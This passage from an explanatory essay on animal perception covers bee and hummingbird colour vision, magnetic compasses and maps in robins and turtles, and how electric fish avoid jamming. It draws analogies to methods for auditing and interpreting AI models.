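Alfred Kühn extended this work across the spectrum and found that bees see ultraviolet. Karl Daumer then worked out how many receptor types contribute to bees' vision by mixing lights and looking for mixtures that bees could not distinguish from other lights.

An eye with three types of colour receptor reduces any light to three numbers. Two lights that produce the same three numbers will look identical, however different they are physically. Daumer found that bees confused a mixture of two lights, which people would call blue and yellow, with a single light of an intermediate wavelength. He also mixed pairs of lights, such as 360 and 490 nanometres, and counted a pair as complementary colours if bees could not tell the mixture from a white that included ultraviolet. From such results he concluded that bees have three primary colours. Later researchers recorded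 from the receptor cells and found three types, most sensitive at 344, 436 and 544 nanometres, within the ranges that Daumer had inferred from behaviour.

Daumer also mixed light from the two ends of the bee's spectrum, ultraviolet and what looks yellow to us. Bees could distinguish the mixture from either component, and could distinguish different mixtures from each other. Biologists call this colour "bee purple", because human purple likewise combines the two ends of our spectrum and matches no single wavelength.

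### Reactions to a fixed band of wavelengths

Some animals respond to wavelength without having true colour vision. Song and Lee (2018), in *Toward a Mechanistic Understanding of Color Vision in Insects*, use "true color vision" to mean the ability to tell stimuli apart by wavelength, regardless of brightness. They contrast it with wavelength-specific behaviour, a response to certain wavelengths that depends strongly on brightness and often serves one purpose, such as foraging or navigation. An insect that moves towards ultraviolet light, and does so more strongly when the light is brighter, may be showing wavelength-specific behaviour.

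Lubbock's experiments don't settle whether ants respond to colour or to brightness, and *Colour vision in ants (Formicidae, Hymenoptera)* finds the same gap in much more recent work. For instance, fire ants digging a nest preferred red glass beads to yellow ones, and green to blue, but the experimenters had not ruled out that the ants chose by brightness. Fewer than a dozen studies in about fifty years have demonstrated true colour vision in ants.

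*Mechanisms of spectral orientation in a diurnal dung beetle* shows how to separate wavelength from brightness. The beetles set a course with an ultraviolet light on one side and a green light on the other, and kept to it when the experimenters showed them either light alone. They could have been recognising each light by its wavelength or by its absolute brightness. When the experimenters repeated the test with each single light ten times dimmer, the beetles no longer kept to their course under either one. An animal using true colour vision should cope with that change, so the beetles were probably not using it. The experimenters couldn't rule out that absolute brightness had guided the beetles in the first test as well.

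### Colours that are not in the rainbow

Most birds have four types of cone, the receptor used for colour vision, so in principle they could see several nonspectral colours. These are colours that, like bee purple, no single wavelength can produce. They arise when light mainly stimulates cone types that are not adjacent in the spectrum. People see one nonspectral colour, purple, while birds might see five, including ultraviolet plus red and ultraviolet plus green.

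Stoddard, Eyster and colleagues (2020), in *Wild hummingbirds discriminate nonspectral colors*, tested this on wild broad-tailed hummingbirds in a field in Colorado. They built two tubes and stood them on tripods about a metre apart. Each tube had an ultraviolet, a blue, a green and a red lamp behind a diffuser that blended the light evenly. They put a saucer of sugar solution beside one colour and one of plain water beside the other, and an observer ten metres away recorded which a bird visited first. They ran 19 experiments over three summers and recorded more than 6,000 visits.

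Using part of Daumer's approach, Stoddard and colleagues tested whether the birds could tell a mixture from each of its components, and from a second mixture in different proportions. They couldn't use his other method, matching a mixture to an intermediate wavelength, because no single wavelength matches ultraviolet plus green.

The birds might have succeeded without using colour at all, and the controls dealt with several ways of doing so:

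- *Position.* Hummingbirds quickly learn where food is, so the experimenters swapped the two stations after every trial, which lasted 25 visits or 15 minutes.
- *Smell, and copying other birds.* In some experiments both tubes showed the same colour, though one saucer still held sugar and the other water. A bird that could smell the sugar, or that followed its neighbours to it, should still have chosen correctly.
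- *Brightness.* In 16 of the 19 experiments the two lights had similar brightness, as estimated from the double cones, a separate type of receptor that birds are thought to use for judging it. The other three involved lights that these cones barely detect, so the experimenters matched the ultraviolet stimulation instead.

Because many of the birds were unmarked and new ones kept arriving, Stoddard and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how often an experienced bird chose the rewarded colour. The estimate averaged 0.83 in the 13 experiments with nonspectral colours, and 0.79 when the choice was between plain red and green. With identical lights it was 0.58, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The model did not allow values below 0.5, which pushes the estimate up slightly.

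One pair of mixtures gives the best evidence that the birds compare the responses of different cones. Stoddard and colleagues calculated that the ultraviolet-sensitive cones received 33% of the total cone stimulation from one mixture and 59% from the other. The absolute response of the green-sensitive cones was about the same for both, so the birds could not have distinguished the mixtures using those cones alone. The ultraviolet-sensitive cones responded differently to the two mixtures, but earlier work suggests that this species doesn't distinguish pure ultraviolet lights by intensity. The birds therefore most likely compared the responses of the two cone types, though other explanations are possible.

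The receptors are less certain than the behaviour. Geneticists have not found the gene for the usual ultraviolet-sensitive pigment in the genome of Anna's hummingbird, though others have reported it in three other hummingbird species. If broad-tailed hummingbirds lack the gene, another pigment must make them sensitive to ultraviolet. That would change the explanation of how they see these colours, but not the finding that they can tell the colours apart.

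The experiments also don't show what ultraviolet plus green looks like to a hummingbird. Stoddard and colleagues say it might be like a chord, in which one can hear both notes, or like an entirely new tone, and that they can't tell which is closer.

### Predicting which colours an animal can tell apart

No one can test every pair of colours, so biologists use models to predict which pairs an animal can tell apart. The most widely used is the receptor-noise model, which Misha Vorobyev and Daniel Osorio published in 1998. It assumes that the animal compares signals from its different receptor types, ignores overall brightness, and that only random noise in the receptors limits its ability to distinguish colours.

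Let *q* be the amount of light that one type of receptor catches. For colours A and B, the difference in signal for receptor type *i* is

Δfᵢ = ln(qᵢ for A ÷ qᵢ for B)

For an animal with two receptor types, whose noise levels are e₁ and e₂, the predicted difference between the colours is

ΔS = |Δf₁ − Δf₂| ÷ √(e₁² + e₂²)

A value of 1 is roughly the smallest difference the animal can detect. With three or four receptor types, the formula has a term for every pair, but the principle is the same.

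Suppose an animal has one ultraviolet receptor type, whose noise is 0.10, and one green type, whose noise is 0.05. The bottom of the fraction is then √(0.01 + 0.0025), or about 0.112. Colour B gives 100 units of light to each type, while colour A gives 120 to the ultraviolet type and 90 to the green. The two signal differences are 0.182 and −0.105, which are 0.288 apart, so ΔS is about 2.6 and the animal should be able to tell A from B. If A gave 110 units to the ultraviolet type and 100 to the green, ΔS would be only 0.85, and the animal should be unable to tell them apart.

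Now suppose that A gives 120 units to both receptors. Both signal differences are 0.182, so they cancel and ΔS is zero. The animal may notice that A is brighter, but the model predicts that it will see no difference in colour. The subtraction excludes brightness from the comparison, and von Frisch used his greys for the same purpose.

Stoddard and colleagues note that birds' behaviour generally agrees with a four-cone model of this type, which is indirect evidence that birds use all four cones. The model is meant for colours near the limit of detection and poorly predicts how different two easily distinguished colours will look. In the hummingbird experiments, which used a simpler measure of distance between colours, the birds did better with more widely separated colours along the line from ultraviolet to green, but there was no clear trend along the line from ultraviolet to red.

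The prediction also depends on knowing what light the animal received. *Distribution of dominant wavelengths predicts jackdaw (Corvus monedula) color discrimination performance* describes jackdaws that had to tell apart colours on a computer monitor. The experimenters intended the colours to be evenly spaced, but when they measured the display, they found some neighbouring colours closer together than planned and others further apart. The drops in the birds' performance mostly followed these irregularities. Without the measurements, the experimenters could easily have mistaken a fault in the display for a peculiarity of jackdaw vision.

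### Kestrels and vole urine

In 1995 Viitala and colleagues reported that kestrels find voles by ultraviolet light. Voles mark their runways with urine and faeces, and captive kestrels detected these marks under ultraviolet but not visible light. Wild kestrels preferred to hunt near nest boxes where the researchers had laid artificial trails of vole urine and faeces. The claim became a standard example of animals using light that people can't see.

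In 2013 Olle Lind and colleagues measured the light that vole urine reflects and the light that passes through a raptor's eye, and neither result supported the claim. Lind told the *Journal of Experimental Biology*, in *Paradox of UV Vision in Raptors Resolved*, that "there is definitely no information in the UV" for finding vole urine, at least with Swedish voles. The eyes of the day-hunting raptors in the study also let through exceptionally little ultraviolet. *Ultraviolet vision in birds* suggests two reasons why raptors' eyes block it. A lens focuses short wavelengths at a different distance from long ones, which would blur the sharp images that raptors need, and ultraviolet can damage the retina of a bird that hunts in the open.

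These measurements make ultraviolet reflection a poor candidate for the stimulus variable, though the qualification about Swedish voles leaves open the possibility that urine elsewhere reflects differently. They don't explain what the kestrels were responding to in 1995. Changing the lamp changes more than one property of a scene, and urine on a trail has a smell as well as a colour. A 2024 article on fruit and seed dispersal, *A review of plant phenolics and endozoochory*, still repeats the original claim as established fact.

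The case shows why it helps to distinguish information present in the world, information that reaches the receptor, and information the animal uses. Vole urine seems to lack even the first kind, because it hardly stands out from its surroundings in the ultraviolet. Songbird plumage does have ultraviolet markings, and enough ultraviolet reaches a raptor's retina for the raptor to see them, though Lind thinks they may be less conspicuous to raptors than to other songbirds. Measurements of feathers and eyes can't show whether raptors use the markings to hunt.

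People may also be too ready to believe such stories. *The spectral transmission of ocular media suggests ultraviolet sensitivity is widespread* points out that biologists look for a special function of ultraviolet vision but rarely do the same for other parts of the spectrum, perhaps only because humans can't see ultraviolet. In birds, longer wavelengths have turned out to matter more than ultraviolet for foraging and choosing a mate.

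The same distinction applies to an AI model. A classifier that receives only a greyscale radar image cannot use the timing of the echoes, even if that timing is informative. An auditor who studied only the radar instrument could credit the classifier with an ability it can't have.

### What a robin's compass measures

In Frankfurt in 1972, Wolfgang and Roswitha Wiltschko showed that robins follow the slope of the Earth's magnetic field lines rather than their polarity. Researchers can test the boundary of ultraviolet with a lamp and a filter, but the magnetic field is everywhere, so the Wiltschkos needed another method.

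Migratory birds make this possible because they are so strongly driven to travel. In the migration season, a caged robin hops and flutters in its migratory direction. Experimenters typically test 10 to 15 birds individually, several times each, and average their headings. When they used coils to turn magnetic north by 120°, the robins turned with it. This shows that the birds use the magnetic field, but a compass needle would have turned too, so it doesn't show which property of the field they detect.

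At Frankfurt the magnetic field has a horizontal part that points north and a vertical part that points down, so the field lines slope into the ground towards the north. Coils can reverse either part or both. Reversing one makes the lines slope the other way, while reversing both flips only the polarity. Wiltschko and Wiltschko (1996), in *Magnetic Orientation in Birds*, review the results, which for robins in spring were as follows.

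| Field | A compass needle points | The lines dip towards the | Robins head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth's field | north | north | north |
| Horizontal part reversed | south | south | south |
| Vertical part reversed | north | south | south |
| Both parts reversed | south | north | north |

In the first two fields, the needle and the slope give the same direction, so the robins' behaviour fits either. In the last two they give opposite directions, and the robins followed the slope both times. The robins therefore have an inclination compass, which distinguishes "poleward", where the lines dip into the ground, from "equatorward", where they rise out of it. A bird needs a sense of up and down to do this, and *Visual system involvement in magnetoreception in birds* explains that gravity provides it.

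An inclination compass should fail at the magnetic equator, where the field lines are level, although a compass needle still works there. Garden warblers, which cross the equator on migration, were disoriented in the laboratory when a level field was their only cue. To keep going south after crossing, they also have to switch from flying equatorward to flying poleward. In autumn, warblers that spent two days in a level field did switch. When the experimenters returned them to a field like Frankfurt's, they headed north, while untreated birds continued to head south.

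Wiltschko and Wiltschko (2021) report in *The discovery of the use of magnetic navigational information* that amphibians and sea turtles also have an inclination compass, while bony fish, mole-rats, bats and spiny lobsters appear to respond to polarity. Researchers therefore have to establish the stimulus variable for each kind of animal, even when the behaviour looks the same.

Not everyone accepts the result for birds. In *Migrating European Robins did not make use of a magnetic inclination compass*, Rabøl (2022) tested robins in inverted fields on a Danish island, out of sight of the stars, and found no sign of an inclination compass. Rabøl adds that very few people outside the Wiltschkos' group have tested the idea. That is a fair complaint, and it means the evidence is less independent than it might seem from the number of species tested. But negative results in this field have misled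 people before. In the 1960s Wallraff tried various cages and found that robins could not orient without the sky. When he borrowed the Frankfurt group's cage, his robins headed in their migratory direction.

### A compass and a map

An animal can use a compass to determine which way it is facing, but it needs some kind of map to determine where it is. The inclination and intensity of the magnetic field could provide such a map. *Disruption of the sea turtle magnetic map sense by a magnetic pulse* uses the term *magnetic signature* for the combination of field properties at a particular place.

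In February 2025 Kayla Goforth and colleagues published evidence that loggerhead turtles can learn such signatures. Their measure was how captive loggerheads behave when they expect food. The turtles raise their heads out of the water, open their mouths, flap their flippers and spin in circles (UNC-Chapel Hill, *Dancing turtles unlock scientific discovery*, 2025).

Scientific American reported that the turtles lived in the laboratory, where coils around their containers reproduced the magnetic fields of real places, such as parts of the Gulf of Mexico and the coast of Maine. Each turtle experienced two of these fields over two months. *The Role of Magnetic Field Detection in Foraging Site Fidelity*, an earlier conference abstract on the work, explains that the fields alternated daily and that the turtles spent equal time in both but were fed in only one. When the researchers later tested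 them without food, the turtles danced more in the field where they had eaten.

The turtles were exposed equally to both fields, so familiarity alone would have made them dance in both. They were tested without food, so they could not have been responding to its smell. A compass sense could not explain the difference in their dancing either, because north would have been detectable in both fields. The turtles must have detected some property that differed between the two places, and according to Nukta's *Dancing turtles show how animals use magnetic fields as a map*, they still remembered it four months later.

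The experiment doesn't show which property that was, because real places usually differ in both inclination and intensity. Earlier experiments had tested the two separately. *Magnetic maps in animal navigation* reports that young loggerheads swam east in a field with the intensity found near North Carolina, and west in one with the intensity found near Portugal. Each direction would help keep turtles at that location within the North Atlantic's circular current system. Other tests had shown that loggerheads also respond to inclination. Red-spotted newts swam south in a field with the inclination found 200 to 400 kilometres north of home, and north in one with an inclination found to the south.

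Birds may also use declination, the angle between magnetic north and true north. Packmor, Kishkinev and colleagues (2024), in *Migratory birds can extract positional information from magnetic inclination and magnetic declination*, found that inclination and declination alone were enough to give reed warblers positional information. To measure declination, a bird would need another way to find true north, such as the stars.

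An animal can also recognise a place without having a map. A turtle could learn to associate one magnetic field with food without knowing which direction to travel to get there. The newts' behaviour is better evidence of a map in this respect, because they chose a heading that would have taken them home. Spiny lobsters did the same when researchers tested them at the site where they were caught, in magnetic fields copied from places about 400 kilometres to the north and south. They chose headings that would have led home from those places.

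Goforth and colleagues also tested whether the turtles' map and compass work in the same way. They exposed turtles to weak magnetic fields oscillating at radio frequencies, which should disturb a magnetic sense that depends on a particular kind of chemical reaction. According to Yale Scientific, turtles that had learned to expect food in a particular magnetic field still danced there with the radio waves on, but turtles that had to use their compass to choose a swimming direction swam in random directions.

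The obvious interpretation is that loggerheads have two magnetic senses with different receptors. On its own, the test doesn't rule out that recognising a familiar field is simply an easier task and survives more interference. However, a strong magnetic pulse does disrupt the map sense, so that sense is not immune to interference in general. The turtles' receptors remain unknown. For identifying the stimulus variable, the useful result is that interference disrupted one response to the magnetic field but not another response to the same field.

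### Applying this to a model

The general method is to list the properties that could drive a response, find inputs for which they would produce different responses, and observe which property the response follows. Von Frisch needed 30 grey cards to do this, and the Wiltschkos needed coils. An auditor can change any number in a model's input directly, and could do things no biologist can, such as rotating the entire atmosphere given to a weather model.

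Suppose a satellite model produces a flood score, and the auditor suspects that it responds either to low near-infrared reflectance or to a surface that reflects more green light than near-infrared. Clear water has both properties and sunlit soil has neither, so a test set of ordinary lakes and fields can't separate the two. Deeply shadowed soil and muddy water can, because each has only one of the properties. The shadowed soil might reflect 4% of green light and 6% of near-infrared, so only its low near-infrared reflectance would raise the score. Muddy water might reflect more green than near-infrared, at 20% and 15%, but 15% is not low. If the score is high for the shadowed soil and low for the muddy water, the model is responding to low near-infrared reflectance, and the user should expect false alarms in the shadows of clouds and cliffs.

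The difficult part is listing the candidate properties. If the score follows neither candidate, the auditor learns only that the list is missing something. Kalmijn's worry about the limits of human imagination applies here too, because people tend to suggest properties they can see in a picture of the data. Better candidates come from the physics of the instrument and a record of how the data were collected, as with the ground around the vehicles in the radar images.

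Edits can also produce inputs outside the range in which a model works. *Sensing Magnetic Directions in Birds* reports that robins lost their direction when the Wiltschkos raised or lowered the strength of the magnetic field by about 25 to 30%. Robins that had lived for a while at a new strength could orient there, so the disorientation did not show that strength set their heading. Birds kept at 150 microtesla could orient at both 150 and their native 46, but not at 81. A model's output may collapse in the same way on an input unlike anything in its training data. A biologist can give the robin time to adjust, but an auditor who retrains the model is no longer testing the same model. It is safer to choose edits that produce inputs the model could plausibly receive.

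The auditor also has to check what the model receives after any resizing, rescaling or filling of gaps, just as the jackdaws' experimenters had to measure the monitor. Almost any edit is likely to change the score, so a useful comparison, like the hummingbirds' identical lights, is an edit of about the same size that leaves every candidate on the list unchanged. If that changes the flood score as much as editing the shadow does, the auditor has not yet found the stimulus variable.

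## Encoding: how one electric behaviour was traced from signal to neurons

The experiments with coils showed that a robin's heading follows the slope of the magnetic field lines, but they couldn't show how the robin's nervous system encodes that slope. Encoding requires internal activity from which an observer could read the slope reliably, even when other things vary. For example, if a fish's nerve cell fires faster when a neighbouring fish comes closer, but also when the neighbour turns side-on, an observer can't read the distance from that cell alone.

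Showing that neurons encode a property doesn't show that the animal uses it. Encoding is also very easy to find in one sense, because the receptors in a fish's skin must together carry everything the fish can learn about the electric field around it, since the information has no other way in. Biologists want to know where in the nervous system a property becomes readable from a few cells by a simple rule, and how it becomes readable there.

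Biologists have traced one behaviour of *Eigenmannia*, a South American fish that finds objects with its own electric field, from signal to neurons in unusual detail. The fish's discharge is a smooth, continuous wave of a few hundred cycles per second (hertz, or Hz). When two of these fish meet and their frequencies are close, each shifts its frequency away from the other's.

### A fish that changes its frequency

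Watanabe and Takeda discovered the behaviour in five fish from a Tokyo dealer and reported it in *The Change of Discharge Frequency by A.C. Stimulus* (1963). An undisturbed fish kept its discharge frequency very steady, and one stayed between 320 and 321 Hz for an hour. In the narrow experimental trough, tapping the desk, switching the light on and off or moving a magnet nearby did not change the frequency.

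When exposed to a weak alternating current close to its own frequency, the fish typically began to change its frequency within a second and settled at a new one after about ten seconds. It lowered its frequency if the current's was higher and raised it if the current's was lower. The response was largest when the two frequencies differed by a few hertz or less, and barely detectable when they differed by more than 10 Hz.

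Watanabe and Takeda also triggered the current from the fish's own discharge, which made the frequency difference exactly zero. The fish then did not respond, whatever delay they set between the two signals. The response evidently required a difference in frequency.

They guessed that the response helps neighbouring fish keep their signals distinct, and later researchers named it the *jamming avoidance response*. Two waves of similar frequency produce a slow beat, a regular rise and fall in strength, which can mask the changes a nearby object causes. Moving the frequencies apart makes the beat faster, and later stages of the fish's nervous system largely filter out fast beats.

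The fish has to work out whether to raise or lower its frequency, but a neighbour 4 Hz above it and one 4 Hz below both produce four beats a second. Watanabe and Takeda suggested that an outside signal might add to the impulses from the receptors, and that a feedback loop that normally steadies the discharge would then slow it down. They called this speculative, and the mechanism turned out to be quite different.

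### Higher or lower?

Take a fish that discharges at 400 Hz, and a patch of its skin where the neighbour's signal is a fifth as strong as its own. If the neighbour is at 404 Hz, the patch receives

s(t) = cos(2π × 400t) + 0.2 cos(2π × 404t)

At the start the two peaks coincide and the combined strength is 1.2. After 62.5 milliseconds the fish has completed 25 cycles and the neighbour 25¼. After 125 milliseconds the neighbour is half a cycle ahead, so its peaks fall on the fish's troughs and the combined strength is down to 0.8. After 250 milliseconds the peaks coincide again.

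Let θ be the angle by which the neighbour has pulled ahead, with 360° for a full cycle. The sum behaves like a single 400 Hz wave whose amplitude A (its strength) and phase φ (how far it runs ahead of the fish's own wave) both change slowly:

A = √(1 + 0.2² + 2 × 0.2 × cos θ)

tan φ = 0.2 sin θ ÷ (1 + 0.2 cos θ)

When θ is 90°, A is √1.04, or about 1.02, and φ is 11.3°. One cycle lasts 2.5 milliseconds, so the combined wave is about 79 microseconds (millionths of a second) early.

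A neighbour at 396 Hz falls behind instead of pulling ahead, which makes θ negative. Cosine is the same for θ and −θ, but sine changes sign. The amplitude therefore goes through the same values as before, but the timing shifts reverse, with early becoming late and vice versa.

| Time (milliseconds) | Amplitude | Timing, neighbour at 404 Hz | Timing, neighbour at 396 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20, highest | on time | on time |
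| 62.5 | 1.02, falling | 79 microseconds early | 79 microseconds late |
| 125 | 0.80, lowest | on time | on time |
| 187.5 | 1.02, rising | 79 microseconds late | 79 microseconds early |

Amplitude alone can't distinguish the two neighbours, and timing alone is little better, because in both cases the wave is alternately early and late, four times a second. The combination does distinguish them. If the wave is early while its amplitude falls and late while its amplitude rises, the neighbour's frequency is higher. If the pattern is reversed, the neighbour's frequency is lower.

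The same result forms a loop when amplitude is plotted vertically and timing horizontally, with early on the left and late on the right. With the neighbour at 404 Hz, the point moves anticlockwise, from the top to the left, the bottom and then the right. At 396 Hz, it moves clockwise around the same loop. A fish that could detect the direction of rotation would know which way to shift without measuring either frequency.

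### Early compared with what?

The timings in the table are relative to the fish's own undisturbed wave. Its skin doesn't receive that wave while a neighbour is near, so the fish needs another timing reference. The obvious candidate is a copy of the command from the *pacemaker*, the group of brain cells that triggers every discharge.

To test this, experimenters injected fish with a drug like curare, which paralyses the muscles and silences the electric organ. The pacemaker keeps running, so its rhythm still shows which way the fish would have shifted its frequency. The experimenters replaced the missing discharge with an artificial one, delivered through electrodes in the mouth and at the tip of the tail, and added a second signal to imitate a neighbouring fish.

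Suppose the pacemaker is running at 400 Hz, the artificial discharge is at 410 Hz and the imitation neighbour is at 407 Hz. The fish would slow down if it compared the neighbour with its own command, because the neighbour's frequency is higher, but speed up if it compared the neighbour with the discharge on its skin, because the neighbour's frequency is lower. In the real experiments, the pacemaker shifted according to the two signals in the water, even though the artificial discharge was not synchronised with the pacemaker. The fish therefore doesn't use a copy of its own command to decide whether to speed up or slow down.

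The other possible reference is a different part of the skin. A neighbour's field enters the body at a different angle from the fish's field, so it contaminates some patches more than others. Suppose the 404 Hz neighbour's field has a relative strength of 0.2 at patch A and only 0.05 at patch B. When the wave at A is 79 microseconds early, the wave at B is 20 microseconds early, so A is 59 microseconds ahead of B. This difference is smaller than with a perfect reference, but it has the right sign.

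The fish cannot know in advance that B is the cleaner patch. If it treats A as the reference for B, then B is late while its amplitude falls, which wrongly indicates a lower-frequency neighbour. But the amplitude at B varies only between 0.95 and 1.05, compared with 0.8 and 1.2 at A. If each patch influences the pacemaker in proportion to its change in amplitude, A has about four times the influence of B, and the fish shifts its frequency in the right direction.

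Walter Heiligenberg and his colleagues tested this account in silenced fish around 1980. They stimulated different areas of skin separately, with computer-generated changes in amplitude and timing, many of which could never occur in nature. The main results were:

- Without a changing difference in timing between at least some parts of the skin, the fish did not respond.
- The same rise in amplitude could speed up the pacemaker or slow it down, depending on whether the wave in that area was early or late compared with another area.
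- The less contaminated area pushed the pacemaker the wrong way, but more weakly than the other area pushed it the right way.

In related experiments, researchers could make a fish shift its frequency in the wrong direction by giving it an artificial discharge whose field was shaped unlike the natural one, together with a strong imitation of a neighbour's signal. The imitation signal could then dominate over much of the skin, and those areas outweighed the rest. A fish that measured the two frequencies and subtracted one from the other would not be expected to make this error.

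Comparing patches is enough in the right conditions, but fish also have a second method. When the experimenters sent both signals through the same pair of electrodes, every patch received the same mixture, and the fish no longer responded to pure sine waves. They could still respond if the artificial discharge had the more complicated wave shape of a natural one.

### From the skin to the midbrain

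*Eigenmannia* has two types of receptor for its own discharge. Amplitude-coding receptors, or P-units, fire on only some cycles of the wave, and on more of them when the signal is stronger. Time-coding receptors, or T-units, fire once in every cycle, at nearly the same point each time.

In a related fish, *Apteronotus*, the firing of an amplitude-coding receptor reveals little about whether another signal's frequency is above or below the fish's own. *Beat encoding at mistuned octaves within single electrosensory neurons* (Barayeu, Schäfer and colleagues, 2023) reports a recording from one such receptor in a fish that discharged at 668 Hz. The receptor's firing rose and fell with the beat in the same way for a signal 69 Hz above the fish's frequency as for one 63 Hz below. The two kinds of beat differ only in small shifts of timing, which the time-coding receptors register.

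The two types of receptor send their signals to separate cells in the hindbrain. Among the cells that receive amplitude signals, some fire more when the strength rises and others when it falls, and they respond little to a steady level. They also lose the slight timing information that the amplitude-coding receptors carry. In the timing pathway, several T-units from one patch of skin connect to a single cell, which fires only when enough of their impulses arrive together. An impulse that arrives much too early or too late has no effect, so the cell's timing is more precise than that of the receptors.

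The timing signals then go to one thin layer of the midbrain. Each small cell there receives one input from its own patch of skin and another from a patch elsewhere, and its firing rate depends on which input arrives first and by how much. After this layer, the pathway carries only the differences in timing between patches.

Adjacent layers combine the timing difference and the amplitude change for each patch of skin. Researchers recording there found *sign-selective* cells, which respond differently depending on whether the neighbouring fish's frequency is higher or lower. For example, a cell might signal a lower-frequency neighbour by firing when the amplitude rises and the patch's timing is early, or when the amplitude falls and the timing is late.

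Knowing the rule from behaviour made these cells much easier to understand. The rule implied that neither pathway could supply the answer alone, so researchers knew to look where the two met. They also knew to vary amplitude and timing independently while recording. Without the rule, someone might have played a range of frequencies and looked for a cell tuned to the neighbour's, but the fish doesn't need such a cell.

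In 1974, before the behavioural experiments with pure sine waves, Henning Scheich reported midbrain cells that responded to the sign and size of the frequency difference. He attributed their responses to the shape of the fish's wave, which makes the beat pattern asymmetrical. The sine-wave experiments later showed that a fish can do without that cue. Recordings could find cells that responded to the right variable, but researchers needed behavioural tests to work out how the fish computed it.

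Biologists also can't infer from the behavioural rule where the computation happens. *Gymnarchus*, the African fish that Lissmann and Machin trained with porous pots, evolved its electric sense independently. Its jamming avoidance response follows the same rule, but the fish compares timing in the hindbrain rather than the midbrain.

### Why one cell at a time is misleading

Most sign-selective cells in the midbrain are unreliable individually. The cell that compares patch A with patch B, for example, can respond wrongly when the neighbour swims round to the other side, because B may then become the more contaminated patch. If it does, a neighbour at 404 Hz makes A late while A's amplitude falls, as a neighbour at 396 Hz did before. The cell then responds as though the neighbour's frequency were lower, although it hasn't changed.

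Many cells like this one, spread over a large area of skin, together give the correct sign of the difference, because the more contaminated patches have larger changes in amplitude. Some cells consistently give the wrong sign, and Heiligenberg compared the cells to a parliament whose members disagree while the majority decides. A researcher who recorded only from this cell, with the neighbour in several positions, might reasonably conclude that it had nothing to do with the sign.

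Further along, the ambiguity gradually disappears. In the next region, the *nucleus electrosensorius*, each cell seems to collect signals from a larger area of skin. Whether a cell responds more to a higher or lower neighbour frequency no longer reverses when the neighbour turns, though its firing still depends on the size of the frequency difference. Just before the pacemaker, in the *prepacemaker nucleus*, cells fire faster whenever the neighbour's frequency is lower and slower whenever it is higher. Their responses vary little with the neighbour's position, and many are about as sensitive as the whole fish.

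*Burst Firing in the Electrosensory System of Gymnotiform Weakly Electric Fish* (Metzen, Krahe and Chacron, 2016) describes a similar progression for another variable, the direction in which an object is moving. In *Apteronotus*, cells in the midbrain distinguish this direction, but the receptors and the hindbrain cells that receive their signals do not.

Pooling also explains how the fish senses timing so precisely. Carr, Heiligenberg and Rose (1986) report in *A time-comparison circuit in the electric fish midbrain. I. Behavior and physiology* that *Eigenmannia* detects timing differences of 400 nanoseconds (0.4 microseconds) between parts of its skin. Measured against a perfect reference, a neighbour's signal about a thousandth as strong as the fish's own would cause a shift of that size. Yet the timing of a single time-coding receptor varies by about 30 microseconds from cycle to cycle,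 75 times as much.

Averaging reduces random error by the square root of the number of measurements, so a 75-fold improvement takes about 5,600 measurements. At 400 cycles a second, fourteen receptors could supply that many in one second if their errors were independent. This rough calculation fits the finding that fish need larger timing differences when the experimenter stimulates a smaller area of skin. The receptors as a group carry information that nobody could read from one receptor on one cycle.

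Looking for single units with a clear meaning is therefore risky at early stages of processing, and the same problem is one reason researchers use sparse autoencoders on AI models. The cells with the clearest responses are hard to interpret for a different reason, which is that they are so close to the output. A cell in the prepacemaker nucleus that fires whenever the neighbour's frequency is lower also fires whenever the fish is about to raise its own. Heiligenberg described these cells as encoding an effort to change frequency. An observer can read the sign of the frequency difference from them, but that doesn't make the sign a better description of what they encode than the command to change frequency. Separating the two would require a fish that detects a neighbour with a lower frequency and doesn't respond.

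### The same information without the reflex

*Sternopygus*, another South American electric fish, has no jamming avoidance response and is largely immune to jamming. Experimenters still trained it to tell whether a signal was above or below its own frequency. The fish naturally moves along with the tube it hides in, so they played a higher or lower signal just before moving the tube. After training, the signal alone made the fish move in the direction paired with it.

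*Sternopygus* also has sign-selective cells in its nucleus electrosensorius. In *Eigenmannia*, glutamate, a chemical that excites nerve cells, raises the discharge frequency when applied to one part of this region and lowers it when applied to another. Destroying either part on both sides of the brain eliminates the corresponding shift. In *Sternopygus*, glutamate had no such effect anywhere in the region.

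An observer could therefore read the sign of the frequency difference from either fish, but only *Eigenmannia* uses it to shift its own frequency. *Sternopygus* may use it socially, since its neighbours' frequencies appear to matter for courtship and perhaps for rank. There are few recordings from *Sternopygus*, so the comparison is less secure than the work on *Eigenmannia*. The comparison also suggests that jamming avoidance could have evolved when an existing ability became connected to the pacemaker.

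### Cells that respond to the unexpected

In all these examples, an observer who knew the whole pattern of signals on the skin could in principle work out how the cells should respond. That isn't possible for some cells in mormyrids, the family of African fish that includes the elephantnose fish. Mormyrids discharge in brief pulses, and every pulse stimulates the fish's own receptors, including those that detect the weak fields of other animals. To notice prey, the fish has to separate the signals caused by its own pulses from the rest.

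Curtis Bell discovered how some cells in the hindbrain do this. He used a drug to stop the electric organ from discharging, while the brain kept sending its commands. He delivered an artificial electric stimulus at a fixed time after each command. At first a cell responded strongly, but the response faded over several minutes.

When Bell stopped the stimulus, the cell responded to the command alone with the reverse of its original response. If the stimulus had made the cell fire more, the cell now fired less at the moment when the stimulus would have come, and vice versa. Researchers call this learned response a *negative image*. It cancels the input that the command predicts, and it fades if the stimulus no longer follows the command.

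To see how this affects attempts to read the cell, suppose, using invented numbers, that it normally fires 20 times a second just after a command and that the stimulus adds 10.

| Firing rate after a command | With the stimulus | Without the stimulus |
|---|---|---|
| Before pairing | 30 | 20 |
| After pairing | 20 | 10 |

A rate of 20 can mean that the stimulus is absent, or that it is present and expected. A recorder who arrived after the pairing and never omitted the stimulus could easily conclude that the cell was insensitive to it. The cell's rate is reliably related to something, but that something is the difference between the actual input and the predicted input:

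rate = 20 + actual input − predicted input

Even with a complete description of the present stimulus, an observer can't interpret the cell's activity without knowing when the fish issued a command and what has usually followed its recent commands.

The prediction comes from granule cells, small cells that receive a copy of the command and pass it on through long fibres. In laboratory tests, a fibre's connection to the receiving cell weakened when the fibre was active just before the cell was excited. A fibre that regularly fires just before excitation that the animal itself causes will therefore contribute less and less, until the reduced input offsets the excitation.

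One difficulty was that the command is brief, but its effects on the receptors last longer. Nathaniel Sawtell and his colleagues showed in 2014 that granule cells respond to the command at a range of delays, so some are active at each moment when cancellation is needed. In 2018 his group reported that negative images improve the detection of prey-like signals, both in the neurons and in the fish's behaviour, which is evidence that the fish uses the negative images as well as encoding them.

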